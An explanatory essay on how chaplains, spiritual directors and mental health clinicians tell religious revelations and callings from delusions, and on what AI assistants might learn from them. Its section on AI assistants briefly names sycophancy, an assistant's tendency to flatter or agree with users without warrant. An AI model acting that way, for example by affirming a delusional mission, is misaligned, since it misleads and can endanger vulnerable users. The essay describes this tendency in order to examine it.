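# What AI assistants can learn from chaplains, spiritual directors and clinicians about reported revelations and callings

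## Revelations, callings and the professionals who hear about them

Chaplains, spiritual directors and mental health clinicians regularly meet people who say that God has spoken to them, that they have had a vision, or that they have a mission to carry out. These professions have norms for responding respectfully without encouraging a delusion or a dangerous plan. People now say the same things to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them have to decide how the assistants should reply. The professions' norms are an obvious source of guidance, although an assistant's position is very different from a bedside chaplain's.

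### What people report

A religious experience is one that the person takes to be contact with God, a spirit, an ancestor or another sacred reality, whatever its cause. The Fetzer Institute, a US foundation that surveys people about spirituality, recorded an example from Deshawna, a 21-year-old Catholic who had overdosed while in high school. She was alone but felt as if a parent were in the room, helping her through, though she didn't describe receiving a message.

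The experience is a revelation when the person takes it to convey a message, command or truth. In *Hearing spiritually significant voices*, Cook, Powell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 58 people, mostly British Christians, who had heard a voice that mattered to them spiritually. One had heard "You're going to marry him, you know". Another had heard "Teach scripture", which is an example of a calling, a conviction that a sacred source is summoning the person to a task, role or way of life. Fourteen of the 58 reported a voice that conveyed a calling, usually to ordained ministry.

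"God spoke to me" can describe quite different events. About half of these respondents heard only voices that sounded out loud, and about a quarter heard only voices that were more like thoughts. A quarter had had the experience only once in their lives. A third reported commands or prompts, so a command alone does not make an experience unusual. The most common theme was comfort, such as "Do not be afraid."

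People can feel called to ordinary work without hearing a voice. In surveys of more than 15,000 US adults in 2018 and 2021, summarised in The Conversation's *Thinking about work as a calling can be meaningful*, about one in five workers saw their job as a spiritual calling. Of these workers, 53% were very satisfied with their jobs, compared with 39% of other workers. They were also less likely to speak up when they perceived discrimination, so even an ordinary calling can lead someone to put up with treatment they should not accept.

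### How common these experiences are

The most recent large US survey on the subject is the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24. *Spiritual experiences* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% of adults feel "the presence of something from beyond this world" at least several times a year, and 33% at least weekly. More than half of Latter-day Saints and of evangelical Protestants feel it at least weekly, while 84% of atheists seldom or never do.

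These numbers depend on the questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *Spiritual experiences* (2023), a shorter, earlier survey that asked mostly about spirituality, drew fewer reports. In it, 45% said they had felt a sudden connection with something beyond this world, and 30% said they had encountered a spirit or unseen spiritual force. Smith and colleagues suspect that the long series of questions on religion in the later survey primed people to recall more.

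Figures for revelations and callings are older. Pew Research Center's *When Americans Say They Believe in God, What Do They Mean?* reports that in 2018, 28% of US adults said God or a higher power talks directly with them, including 45% of evangelicals and 60% of those in the historically Black Protestant tradition. When Baylor University asked a narrower question in a 2007 survey of 1,648 adults, a fifth said they had heard God speak, The Washington Times reported in 2008. According to Patheos' *The Overlooked Dimension of American Religious Life*, 44% of Baylor's respondents said they had "felt called by God to do something".

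Britain is less religious, but the experiences are still common there. *Grateful Britain?* (2025), a King's College London report, polled 2,050 UK adults in October 2025 and found that 54% had at some time felt that someone or something was personally guiding them or watching over them, as had 42% of those with no religion. The researchers warn that online panels like theirs may overstate belief. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, belief in heaven was 14 percentage points higher in their poll than in the 2022 World Values Survey, a larger study that uses random sampling. Differences in the answer options may explain part of the gap.

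The review *Culture and Hallucinations* cites the anthropologist Erika Bourguignon, who examined records of 488 societies and found that hallucinations played a part in ordinary ritual in 62% of them. People in those societies valued the experiences, and drugs did not usually cause them.

Psychotic illness is far rarer. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects about 1 person in 345 worldwide. The Treatment Advocacy Center's *Schizophrenia Fact Sheet* gives a broader US figure, which includes related disorders, of 1.2% of adults aged 18 to 65. Even if all of those people were among the 28% who say God talks with them, they would make up only about 4% of that group. Other illnesses can also cause voices and visions, so the share who are ill could be higher than 4%, but no plausible addition would make it a majority. In *Beyond self, time, and space*, Wittmann (2026)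 reviews surveys of a wider class of unusual experiences, including apparitions and precognitive dreams, and finds that these experiences are considerably more common than the psychiatric conditions people associate with them. Wittmann is sympathetic to parapsychology, but this comparison does not depend on accepting any paranormal claim.

Hearing a voice that nobody else hears is more specific than sensing a presence, but it is also fairly common. *The impact of religiosity, anxiety and depression on proneness to auditory hallucinations* cites studies in which 10 to 25% of people had heard such a voice at least once. In the survey by Cook and colleagues, 44 of the 58 respondents said they had no psychiatric diagnosis, and only one reported schizophrenia.

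All of this describes the general population, but the people who come to a particular professional are not a random sample of it. Cook and colleagues found most of their respondents through the *Church Times*, an Anglican newspaper. An earlier study with a similar questionnaire recruited 153 voice hearers through clinical networks, hearing-voices groups and mental health forums, and only 17% had no diagnosis. A report of hearing God's voice is weak evidence of illness on its own, but a psychiatrist on a ward will meet a very different mix of cases from a parish priest.

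### Chaplains

A chaplain is a trained spiritual caregiver who works in an institution such as a hospital, prison, army or university, usually as its employee, and serves people of any faith or none. *Meeting Patients Where They're At* (Bezabih, Nourriz and colleagues, 2025) explains that in hospitals, a nurse or doctor most often asks for the chaplain after noticing that a patient is in serious distress. Chaplains also look in on patients during rounds, and some patients ask for them.

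The core of the training is Clinical Pastoral Education (CPE), in which students care for patients under supervision and study their own work with teachers and peers. Anton Boisen, an early US hospital chaplain who helped found CPE, had been a psychiatric patient diagnosed with schizophrenia. He wanted patients to be able to define their experiences of "madness" on their own terms, with help from someone with religious training.

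In the United States a chaplain can go on to seek board certification. The Association of Professional Chaplains' *Requirements and Definitions for Board Certified & Associate Certified Chaplains* asks for:

- a master's degree and 72 semester hours of graduate study in all (applicants from Buddhist and Indigenous traditions may be able to count mentored study instead);
- a current endorsement from the applicant's own faith group;
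- four units of CPE;
- 2,000 hours of work as a chaplain after that;
- an interview with a committee of certified chaplains, who assess 29 skills.

The association's certifying affiliate, BCCI (2025), requires at least 400 hours for each unit of CPE, with at least half of them clinical and a quarter in the classroom, so four units take at least 1,600 hours. Certified chaplains answer to their employer, the certifying board and the faith group that endorses them. The hospital network AdventHealth's *The Board Certification Process* lists the board and the faith group as two sources of accountability for competent and ethical care.

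Chaplains' aims are harder to define. Bezabih and colleagues note that the work has no universal standard, and they describe it as non-prescriptive. The chaplain keeps the patient company, listens, and asks questions such as "What does this mean to you?" Chaplains learn never to impose their own beliefs or even offer their own interpretation of a patient's situation. They perform a ritual if the patient requests one. They also learn to recognise when a need is psychiatric and refer the patient on.

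### Spiritual directors

A spiritual director meets someone regularly, often about once a month, to help them notice and interpret their experience of God. Bezabih and colleagues count directors among the specialists in spiritual care, but directors have much looser institutional ties than chaplains, and many have no employer for this work. They may be clergy, members of religious orders or lay people. They see visitors at a parish, a retreat house or their own home, sometimes for a fee.

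Retreat centres, seminaries and religious orders train spiritual directors, typically part-time and with supervised practice. Neither the United States nor Britain licenses directors, and anyone may use the title. Directors are accountable to a supervisor, who reviews their work with them, and to a church or religious superior if they have one. Voluntary codes of ethics also set standards for their work. A director usually works within the person's own tradition and can draw on its practice of discernment, which means testing over time whether an impulse, message or calling comes from God.

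### Mental health clinicians

Psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers and counsellors work in hospitals, clinics, public health services and private practice. Psychiatrists are physicians with specialist training. Clinical psychologists generally hold doctorates, while social workers and counsellors in the United States generally hold master's degrees. US states license all four professions. In Britain, psychiatrists answer to the General Medical Council, which can end their right to practise.

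Therapists aim to diagnose mental illness and to treat or prevent its symptoms. A therapist may talk about religion with a patient and, unlike a chaplain, may offer an interpretation or a recommendation. But Bezabih and colleagues point out that therapists do not give blessings or sacraments, and that simply keeping someone company is not the purpose of a session.

Clinicians use several terms when a religious claim raises the question of illness. *Psychosis*, a page from the NHS trust Oxford Health, describes psychosis as a state in which people lose some contact with reality. Its two main symptoms are hallucinations and delusions. A hallucination is a perception, such as a voice, with no external source. A delusion is a fixed belief that the person holds despite strong contrary evidence and that their culture or religious community does not ordinarily share. The National Alliance on Mental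 Illness (NAMI) also includes the person's culture in its definition. A religious delusion is a delusion with religious content, such as the belief that one is the Messiah, and the term is not a criticism of religion. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, usually lasting a week or more, in which people may sleep little, talk fast and take up grand plans. Severe mania can include psychosis.

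"Hallucination" is an awkward word here because it implies that nothing outside the mind produced the voice, which a believer may dispute. In *Spiritually significant hallucinations*, a guide for psychiatrists, Cullinan, Woods and colleagues (2024) keep the word but insist that such experiences are common and do not prove that someone is ill.

### AI assistants

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. When a user sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far and any instructions from the company that runs it, then calculates which short piece of text is likely to come next. It adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Each reply is therefore based partly on the user's own account of events, which may make up most of the text the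 model processes after a long conversation. Developers also train the model on judgements, many of them made by people, about which replies are better. People tend to like replies that agree with them, and this is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted.

People already bring religious questions to AI assistants. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old relative had died in a car crash. A well-known guru told her mother that the death was due to karma. The family turned to ChatGPT, which one of them described as easier because it was "not judging you".

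### Two errors

Anyone who hears about a revelation or a calling can go wrong by treating faith as illness. Bhugra and Osbourne (2004) wrote in *Spirituality and Psychiatry* that their profession had often seen religious feeling as pathological and had not trained its members to deal with it. Patients who expect disapproval may hide their experiences, and the clinician then lacks the information needed to judge whether something is wrong. Cullinan and colleagues add that patients who are disbelieved may become unwilling to accept any treatment, including treatment that would help.

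The opposite error is to feed a delusion or a dangerous plan. Collusion means affirming or adding to a delusional belief, in words or by acting as if it were true. In one of the fictitious cases that Cullinan and colleagues built from clinical experience, a 20-year-old Muslim man hears voices telling him to kill his father. He believes the voices are jinn (spirits in Islamic tradition) and is desperately resisting them. His imam's prayers helped at first, but now he is worse, and his family tells him he is not praying hard enough. A listener who accepted the family's explanation and did nothing more would leave both men in danger. A person in good mental health can also make a dangerous plan, such as to stop taking insulin because they have decided that God wants them to.

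Joanna Barber, who co-wrote the guide and contributed its patient perspective, took her troubles to a church before she had any contact with psychiatry. Repeated exorcisms helped for a while, but then her troubles came back worse, and she left feeling blamed and guilty. Yet she also warns clinicians that dismissing such experiences as worthless symptoms hurts patients and drives them away.

Another case in the guide is a 50-year-old teacher who calls herself a prophet and hears voices about the end of the world. A priest supports her interpretation, her church respects her and her students like her, but her colleagues worry because she has begun to teach her prophecies in lessons. Those facts alone don't show whether she is ill, so a listener could be reinforcing an illness by agreeing with the priest or treating her faith as a disease by sending her for treatment.

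## How clinicians tell a religious experience from a delusion

A clinician who hears about a revelation has to work out whether the patient is ill. Psychiatry has no test for whether God actually spoke, though religious communities have their own. Psychiatrists and psychologists have proposed several lists of criteria for telling religious experience from illness. These lists are useful reminders of what to ask, but nobody has shown that they sort new patients correctly.

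### The definition of a delusion

Most clinicians in the United States diagnose patients using the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Under the fifth edition, DSM-5 (2013), a belief must be false and firmly held despite conflicting evidence to count as a delusion. The manual's glossary exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith.

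This exemption matters more for religious claims than for most others, because evidence against them is hard to find. A clinician can find out whether the neighbours are poisoning a patient's water, but no test could show that God did not speak to the patient last night. Without the exemption, ordinary belief in the resurrection, which people hold firmly and cannot prove, might count as a delusion.

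Even when a religious belief is exempt, one member's particular version of it may not be. For example, a church may teach that God speaks to people, while nobody in it accepts that God has told one member to lead the nation. The psychiatrists David Greenberg and Eliezer Witztum met this problem among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. The Spiritual Competency Resource Center (SCRC), which trains clinicians, summarises their answer in *DSM-IV Religious and Spiritual Problems*. In their experience, psychotic experiences were very personal, such as a special message from a religious figure, and went beyond what the community accepted. The patient might also be terrified, think of little else, or neglect washing and social life. A therapist who does not know the religion's basic teachings will find it hard to judge whether an experience is unusually personal or goes beyond what the community accepts.

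DSM-5 also has cautions under particular diagnoses. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) quotes the manual's note on brief psychotic disorder, according to which people may hear voices in some religious ceremonies, but the voices do not usually persist and most of the community does not find them abnormal. Under another note, feeling detached from oneself does not count as a disorder when people bring it on deliberately through meditation, though some people later lose control over these states and come to fear them.

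In 1994 the DSM added a separate category, "religious or spiritual problem", for difficulties that are not mental disorders, after the psychologist David Lukoff and two colleagues proposed it. According to Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida (2009), in *Differential diagnosis between spiritual experiences and mental disorders of religious content*, a religious problem concerns the beliefs and practices of an institution, as in a crisis of faith or a conversion. A spiritual problem concerns the person's relationship with a transcendent being or force, and may follow a mystical or near-death experience. A clinician can use the category for someone who is shaken by a vision but not ill. However, it gives little help in deciding whether someone is ill because, as Lindahl and colleagues point out, its description is mostly about losing or questioning religious values.

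### Why religious content settles little

Many people with psychosis have religious delusions. *Religious psychopathology* (Cook, 2015) reviewed 55 studies of religious content in delusions and hallucinations. Among patients with delusions, the share whose delusions had some religious content ranged from 1.1% to 80%, but was more typically between 20% and 60%.

Part of this spread comes from loose definitions. Eight of the studies did not say what they counted as religious, and the others disagreed about magic, witchcraft and spirit possession. The 80% figure comes from a study of only ten patients. Rates also vary by country. One research team found religious or supernatural delusions in 25.1% of deluded patients in Korea and 1.1% in China. Cook thinks culture is the most likely explanation for contrasts like this. SCRC makes the same point with the example of a patient who might once have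 claimed to be St Luke and may now claim to be Luke Skywalker.

Religious content is not a reliable sign of severity either. In some of the studies Cook reviewed, patients with religious delusions had worse symptoms and functioned less well than other patients. Other studies found no such difference, and in one of them the two groups responded equally well to four weeks of treatment.

Since healthy believers and psychotic patients may both talk about God's voice, psychiatrists have traditionally paid more attention to the form of an experience than to its content. They ask whether the patient has hallucinations or delusions, whatever they are about. Cook argues that this habit can make clinicians lose interest in religious themes that matter a great deal to the patient.

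Religious and psychotic experiences overlap in form. Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida describe a comparison of autobiographical accounts of mystical experience and of schizophrenia. Writers in both groups had felt surrounded by light, lost the boundary between themselves and other things, and had a strong sense of communion with the divine. The clearest differences were that the mystics' thought and speech stayed orderly and their experiences were brief.

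At a research centre in Oxford, Mike Jackson studied people's accounts of spiritual experiences. Some described benign experiences that a clinic would probably have diagnosed as psychotic symptoms. In *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology* (1997), Jackson and the psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford concluded that neither form and content, nor accompanying symptoms, nor known causes could distinguish spiritual experience from illness. They argued that the difference lies in how the experience fits into the person's own values and beliefs.

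### The proposed criteria

Lukoff published an early set of criteria in 1985. He wanted to identify what he called spiritual emergencies, which are crises that may look psychotic but are likely to turn out well. SCRC gives his three conditions:

- The experience resembles a known type of spiritual crisis. For a mystical experience, this means an ecstatic mood, a sense of new knowledge, altered perception and orderly thought, and any delusions have mythical themes such as rebirth, a mission or a battle between good and evil.
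- The signs point to a good outcome. The person functioned well beforehand, the symptoms came on within three months, a stressful event set them off, and the person is curious about what is happening.
- The person is not at significant risk of suicide or of killing someone.

A person with delusions can still qualify under this scheme. Someone who believes he is a messiah might qualify, while someone who believes the Mafia is poisoning his food would not. This dividing line is questionable because many psychotic patients have religious delusions. An ecstatic mood and a sudden understanding of life's mysteries can also be signs of mania. Lukoff described the criteria as hypotheses and said researchers still had to test whether different clinicians would apply them the same way and whether the criteria would pick out the right people.

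Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida examined 135 articles and identified nine features that authors commonly associated with a healthy spiritual experience. They ranked the features by how widely authors agreed on them. Most of the features have exceptions, and the two researchers advised clinicians to consider all nine together.

1. The experience does not make the person suffer. The early stages of a healthy experience can be painful, however, and people who have had near-death experiences may feel depressed or doubt their own sanity.
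2. The person continues to function at work and with other people. Even so, someone may feel out of step with everyday life for a while after a mystical experience.
3. The experience is short and happens only occasionally. Trained mediums are an exception, since some sustain such states for longer without harm to their mental health.
4. The person has insight, which here means being able to doubt whether the experience was objectively real. People may not manage this during or soon after a mystical experience.
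5. The experience fits the person's cultural or religious background. But a near-death experience can baffle a congregation as much as it baffles the person who had it.
6. The person has no other mental disorder. The more signs of illness there are in the rest of someone's life, the more likely it is that the experience belongs to the illness.
7. The person has some control over the experience and can keep it from disrupting daily life.
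8. The person grows as a result, and personal, social and working life become richer over time.
9. The experience turns the person's attention towards other people. The authors worry that a self-centred experience isolates people and leaves them more entangled in delusional thinking.

A Christian who is sure that God answered a prayer would fail the fourth item, although that certainty is normal in many churches. The review also covers a more workable version by the psychiatrist Andrew Sims. He thought that a person with a healthy experience might describe it with matter-of-fact conviction, but would understand why others did not believe it and would be careful about whom to tell.

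### The case of Simon

Fulford has long used one of Jackson's cases to teach these problems. "Simon" was a 40-year-old Black American lawyer from a middle-class Baptist family. He was not especially religious, and in one version of the story he had given up his faith long before. He had had a few psychic experiences and sometimes consulted a professional seer. When a group of colleagues took legal action that threatened his career, he set up a small altar in his front room and prayed there. After an emotional evening, he found that candle wax had run onto his father's Bible and marked certain words. The marked words had no explicit meaning, but Simon took them as a message from God that he had a special mission.

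Fulford (2022), in *A Psychiatric Case Study and the Role of Analytic Philosophy*, reports that Simon received more revelations over about the next 18 months, mostly through images in melted wax. He carried photographs of these images and saw symbols from the Book of Revelation in them, but they meant nothing to his family or friends. Thoughts also came into his head that did not seem to follow from his own thinking. He concluded that he was "the living son of David" and the captain of the guard of Israel. He had no doubt about any of this, and other people's scepticism did not upset him.

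*The Third Revolution* (Fulford and Stanghellini, 2008) adds that Simon heard God's voice, had visions and believed his colleagues were agents of Satan. He interpreted the cold he had on the day of his interview as a satanic trial. Yet he used the wax messages to guide his defence in court, and he won. His career prospered, and he spent some of the fortune he made on a foundation for the study of religious experience.

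The two main diagnostic manuals of the time led to different conclusions. Simon had what psychiatrists call a delusional perception, in which someone sees an ordinary thing, such as wax on a page, and gives it a delusional meaning. Under ICD-10, the World Health Organization's manual, that was enough for a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder. Criterion B for schizophrenia in the DSM also requires that the person's work, relationships or self-care have fallen markedly below their earlier level. Simon's work had improved, so Fulford and Stanghellini conclude that his experiences were spiritual and not pathological.

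That conclusion goes too far, because Criterion B can rule out schizophrenia but not every other disorder. The DSM-5 diagnosis of delusional disorder, for example, applies to people who function fairly well apart from the direct effects of the delusion. Simon's voices and visions would complicate that diagnosis, but his good functioning would not exclude it.

The argument also depends on how the court case ended. If Simon had lost, his career might have collapsed, and he would then have counted as ill by the same reasoning, even though the wax, the voices and his beliefs would have been the same.

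Fulford (2017), in *Values and Values-based Practice*, acknowledges that Simon's relationships may have worsened while his work improved, and that someone would then have to decide which mattered more. Fulford argues that judging how well a person functions always involves values. Doctors rarely notice this when they assess a heart, because nearly everyone agrees on what a heart should do, but people disagree widely about how to live. This matters especially for callings. A lawyer who leaves a successful practice to enter a monastery has lost income and status, and may see less of old friends, but many Catholics would admire the choice.

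Simon's case also shows how the nine criteria can pull in different directions.

| Criterion | What is known about Simon | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | He found his role a heavy responsibility but felt it gave him strength | Religious experience |
| Functioning | His work improved; his relationships may have worsened | Religious experience, with some doubt |
| Duration | The revelations continued for about 18 months | Illness |
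| Insight | He was completely convinced | Illness |
| Cultural fit | The symbols were biblical, but family and friends saw nothing in them | Illness |
| Other disorders | He had voices, visions and suspicions about colleagues, but no separate diagnosis | Unclear |
| Control | He chose to pray, but some thoughts came unbidden | Unclear |
| Growth | He felt wiser, and his career prospered | Religious experience |
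| Concern for others | He felt bound to deliver God's message, but much of it was about his own rank | Unclear |

Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida give no rule for weighing mixed results like this. The evidence in Simon's favour also came late. A clinician who met him before the verdict would have seen a man in legal trouble who was certain that wax drippings carried messages from God, and could not have known that his career would flourish.

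Simon seems to do better by Lukoff's criteria. He had functioned well, his experiences began suddenly after a stressful event, and they involved a mission and a battle between good and evil. He could also describe them coherently. The two lists give different results largely because Lukoff was trying to predict recovery, and a person can recover from a real psychotic episode.

### Comparisons of believers and patients

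Peters, Day and colleagues (1999), in *Delusional ideation in religious and psychotic populations*, gave questionnaires about delusional ideas to healthy members of new religious movements (Druids and Hare Krishnas), hospital patients with delusions, and control groups outside the movements. The members reported more delusional ideas than the controls did. They held about as many as the patients, and about as firmly, but were less distressed and less preoccupied. Strong conviction was therefore a poor way to tell the members and patients apart, which counts against the insight criterion.

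*Social relationships and quality of life moderate distress associated with delusional ideation* (Lim, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) compared 29 members of a new religious movement, 25 people with psychotic disorders and 63 controls. As its title indicates, the distress associated with delusional ideas depended partly on people's relationships and quality of life. A lonely person may therefore suffer more from an experience than someone with the same experience and a supportive congregation. If so, distress is a good reason to offer help but weaker evidence that the experience is an illness.

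Studies of voice hearing also suggest that distress is a sign of disorder. In the guide for psychiatrists, Cullinan and colleagues cite a review that found the most notable psychological difference between the voices of people with and without psychotic disorders was the more negative emotional tone of the patients' voices. Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida describe another study, in which people without a disorder were not alarmed by their voices and had some control over them, while people with schizophrenia were disturbed by theirs and had none.

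These comparisons probably make distress look more useful than it is. Distress often brings people to a psychiatrist, so a cheerful person with a developing psychosis is more likely to be missing from a sample of patients. Relying on distress is dangerous in cases of mania, because a person may feel wonderful while spending the family's savings on a mission.

### How Buddhist teachers decide

Lindahl and colleagues studied how religious teachers make such decisions in practice. They interviewed 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had run into difficulties and 32 experts, mostly meditation teachers, some of whom were also clinicians. The meditators belonged to Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions. About a third had a psychiatric history, and 72% had run into difficulties during intensive retreats. The researchers searched the transcripts for every reason people gave for calling an experience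 religious or pathological, or for intervening.

They found 11 kinds of reason, most of which overlap with the nine criteria above. The new one was the teacher's own skill and resources. Several teachers said in effect that they would refer a student to someone else when they no longer knew what to do, whatever the student's experience was.

The traditions disagreed even about basic signs. One Theravāda teacher called any vision or hallucination a big red flag. A Zen teacher told a student that her hallucination was encouraging but that she should let it go. Tibetan teachers and practitioners often regarded visions, voices, bliss and even paranoia as natural side effects of practice. Distress was not a clear sign of a problem either, because some Theravāda teachers expected students to pass through a stage of terror. They distinguished students who could sit with the terror from those who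 had to run out of the room. One teacher thought each difficult stage should last no more than a day, while another thought the stages together could take months or years.

Communities also responded differently to similar behaviour. When a nun prompted a Zen practitioner to begin walking meditation, he roared at her, then laughed hysterically. A monk told him "this is not Zen" and sent him away until he could control himself. The practitioner later concluded that he had been manic. In another community, a woman in a trance yelled when someone interrupted her. Members led her out of the shrine hall and sat with her until she was calmer, and she stayed on the retreat.

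The teachers agreed more about when to act. They consistently treated suicidal thoughts as a reason to intervene, and they were very concerned about lost sleep, mania, delusions and disruptive behaviour. One teacher intervened when a student became ecstatic while hardly eating or sleeping. Another practitioner misjudged distances, hit seven parked cars and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Even a teacher who expected visions could recognise that danger.

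Lindahl and colleagues conclude that deciding whether someone needs help is often more important than deciding what kind of experience they are having. This is sensible, because a person who has not slept for four nights needs attention whatever the experience is. But clinicians still need a diagnosis to choose a treatment, and delaying treatment for psychosis may make the illness more likely to become chronic.

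The study can't show that the teachers judged correctly. The interviews were retrospective, and the researchers deliberately recruited people who had difficulties to report. Most participants were white Americans in traditions that often teach people to let visions go. A Pentecostal pastor or a Sufi teacher, whose tradition may value messages from God, could well draw the boundaries differently.

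### Problems with the criteria

The largest problem is the lack of prospective testing. A prospective test would apply the criteria when people first report an experience, follow them for several years, and count how many the criteria classified correctly. Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida found few studies of this kind in 2009. Menezes Júnior, Alminhana and Moreira-Almeida later interviewed 115 people seeking help in spiritualist groups, and again noted that few studies had examined the criteria. In 2020, Lindahl and colleagues were still calling for prospective research.

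Much of the evidence comes from people whom researchers or clinicians had already classified. Jackson and Fulford, for example, compared five people who had had spiritual experiences with five who were recovering from psychosis and understood it in religious terms. The spiritual experiences were generally shorter, more controlled and more open to doubt. But the comparison covered only ten people, and the pattern didn't fit Simon, whose case they also discuss. His experiences lasted 18 months and he never doubted them.

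Some criteria, most clearly personal growth, classify an experience by its outcome. If a vision counts as spiritual because the person later flourished, nobody can apply that criterion on the day the person reports it. Lindahl and colleagues found that teachers who expected a difficult experience to lead to growth sometimes recommended more meditation, which may have made matters worse. Judging by results also lets a teacher credit the practice for successes and blame failures on the student's mental health.

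A psychiatric history can lead to similar circular reasoning. If people treat every unusual experience of someone with a diagnosis as a symptom, they will never recognise any of that person's experiences as religious. Some meditation teachers likewise assumed that any student who got into serious trouble must have had an earlier illness or trauma. One meditator could not think of any, and said the experience itself was the most traumatic thing that had ever happened to her.

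Judging beliefs by how well they fit a person's culture is unfair to converts. Cullinan and colleagues advise clinicians to ask about recent, rapid changes in belief and whether the person's community shares them. In one of their fictitious cases, a 26-year-old man who became a Christian within the past year now prays and reads the Bible for many hours a day. His old friends would find this strange, and his beliefs have changed quickly, but the same is true of many healthy converts. A clinician should worry because the man hears the devil saying he deserves to die in pain.

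Founders of religions do even worse on this test, because at first no community shares their revelation. Millions of people may believe the message a century later, although the founder's experience has not changed. The exemption can also fail in the opposite direction, by covering a harmful belief that an isolated group shares.

The internet has made it harder to decide which group's acceptance of a belief should matter. *Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* (2019) describes how easily people can now find supposed evidence for fringe beliefs and others who hold them. A man whose church rejects his prophecy may find a few hundred people online who accept it. A clinician can reasonably give more weight to a community that knows him and would notice if he stopped eating than to followers who have only read his posts.

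All the lists also encourage clinicians to choose between two labels. The anthropologist and psychiatrist Roland Littlewood objected to this in *Commentary on "Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology"*, his reply to Jackson and Fulford. He saw no reason why a single case had to be either pathological or spiritual, except that clinicians and clergy want clarity and order. *Finding order within the disorder*, a psychiatric case study, supports him. It describes a person whose delusions during a psychosis added to their sense of meaning.

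Cullinan and colleagues therefore refuse to give a checklist for spotting illness. They fear that clinicians would tick boxes and stop listening, and recommend instead considering the diagnosis and the spiritual meaning separately in every case. A psychiatrist can then tell a patient that she has bipolar disorder and needs treatment, without telling her that her sense of God's presence was worthless. Barber, the patient who co-wrote the guide, says that people who believe they did not pray hard enough can even find the idea of illness a relief, once they are ready to accept it.

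This approach is more humane than a checklist, but clinicians still need criteria. The guide tells them to ask about emotional impact, daily functioning and other symptoms of illness. These questions help a clinician notice what needs attention, and no single answer has to settle the case.

### What takes time or other people's help

A clinician can learn some of these things in one conversation by asking whether the experience is frightening, whether it is still going on and how sure the patient is about its source. The clinician can also notice whether the patient's speech is hard to follow. All of this may change within days, particularly if the patient is becoming manic.

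Clinicians need to observe a patient over time to judge duration and growth. A patient can say when the voices began, but the clinician has to wait to find out whether they fade. Deterioration is also easiest to see by comparing the patient's condition this week with last month. One meditation teacher who was also a clinician told Lindahl and colleagues that he might not be able to tell the difference at all in an emergency room, because he relied on having known a person for years.

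A clinician often needs to hear from someone else to judge how well a patient is functioning, whether the experience fits their culture and whether they show concern for others. A man may sincerely report that his mission has improved his marriage when his wife is about to leave him. Cullinan and colleagues suggest asking the patient's permission to speak to family, friends or a faith leader, who can say whether the beliefs are new and whether the community shares them. One such source may not be enough. In their case of the prophet who teaches schoolchildren, her priest supports her but her colleagues are worried. An AI assistant usually has only the user's account of what such people think.

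Checking for other disorders requires an examination and sometimes medical tests. Cook's review includes psychosis related to epilepsy, and in one Japanese study 7 of 30 patients who became psychotic after seizures had religious delusions. A pastor or a friend could notice that such a person had changed, but would need a doctor to find the cause.

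## Responding without affirming or denying the source

Finding out whether someone is ill can take weeks, but a person who has just said that God spoke to them expects a reply now. Many chaplains and therapists suspend judgment, engaging with the person and the experience without affirming or denying its supernatural source. They are trying to avoid collusion without confronting the person by saying directly that the experience or belief is false or a symptom.

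### What suspended judgment is

Suppose a man in hospital tells a chaplain that God spoke to him in the night and chose him to lead a religious revival. The chaplain could reply in several ways.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the man is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | "Then you must start at once. Who will you tell first?" | The chaplain believes in his mission |
| Polite agreement | "How wonderful. I'm sure He did." | The chaplain believes him |
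| Confrontation | "That wasn't God. It's part of your illness." | The chaplain thinks he is wrong |
| Evasion | "I see. And how are you sleeping?" | The chaplain doesn't want to talk about it |
| Suspended judgment | "That's a big thing to hear. What was it like?" | The chaplain is interested and hasn't taken a side |

If the chaplain agrees only to be polite or kind, the man can't know that, and he may tell his family that the chaplain has confirmed his mission. If the man is deluded, the chaplain is also colluding in the delusion.

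Evasion is easy to confuse with suspended judgment, because in both cases the chaplain doesn't take a side. A chaplain who suspends judgment keeps talking about the experience, while an evasive one changes the subject. The difference is clearest when a man who reports a revelation asks, "Do you think it was God?" If the chaplain doesn't know, "I don't know" is a straight answer. "What matters is what you think" is evasive, because the man asked for the chaplain's opinion.

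Clinicians have had reasons to prefer confrontation. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* describes a "doctor-knows-best" approach, in which the clinician tries to teach the patient that the belief is a symptom. Patients who accept that they are ill are more likely to take their treatment, so one might expect this teaching to help. Many psychiatrists were also trained not to respond to delusional beliefs, and many clinicians still fear that discussing such beliefs with empathy will make the beliefs worse.

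### How psychiatrists avoid patients' questions

Psychiatrists who don't want to discuss a delusion often become evasive. In *Engagement of Patients with Psychosis in the Medical Consultation*, McCabe, Heath and colleagues (2002) filmed and transcribed 32 routine appointments in London between seven psychiatrists and patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. Psychotic symptoms came up about 1.4 times per appointment, for an average of 67 seconds each time, or roughly a minute and a half of a 15-minute meeting. Patients raised the subject as often as doctors did, but the doctors mostly asked how frequent or severe the symptoms were, while the patients wanted to talk about what the experiences meant and what caused them.

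One patient told his psychiatrist that he had been afraid to come because everyone hated him, and that people were against him because he was God. The psychiatrist wrote notes and said "mm". After seven seconds of silence, he asked the patient's mother what she could tell him. Later, while the psychiatrist and the mother were arranging the next appointment, the patient interrupted to ask why people didn't believe him when he said he was God. The psychiatrist replied, "What should I say now?" and laughed. He then told the patient that he was free to believe it and others were free not to, and gave him his appointment card.

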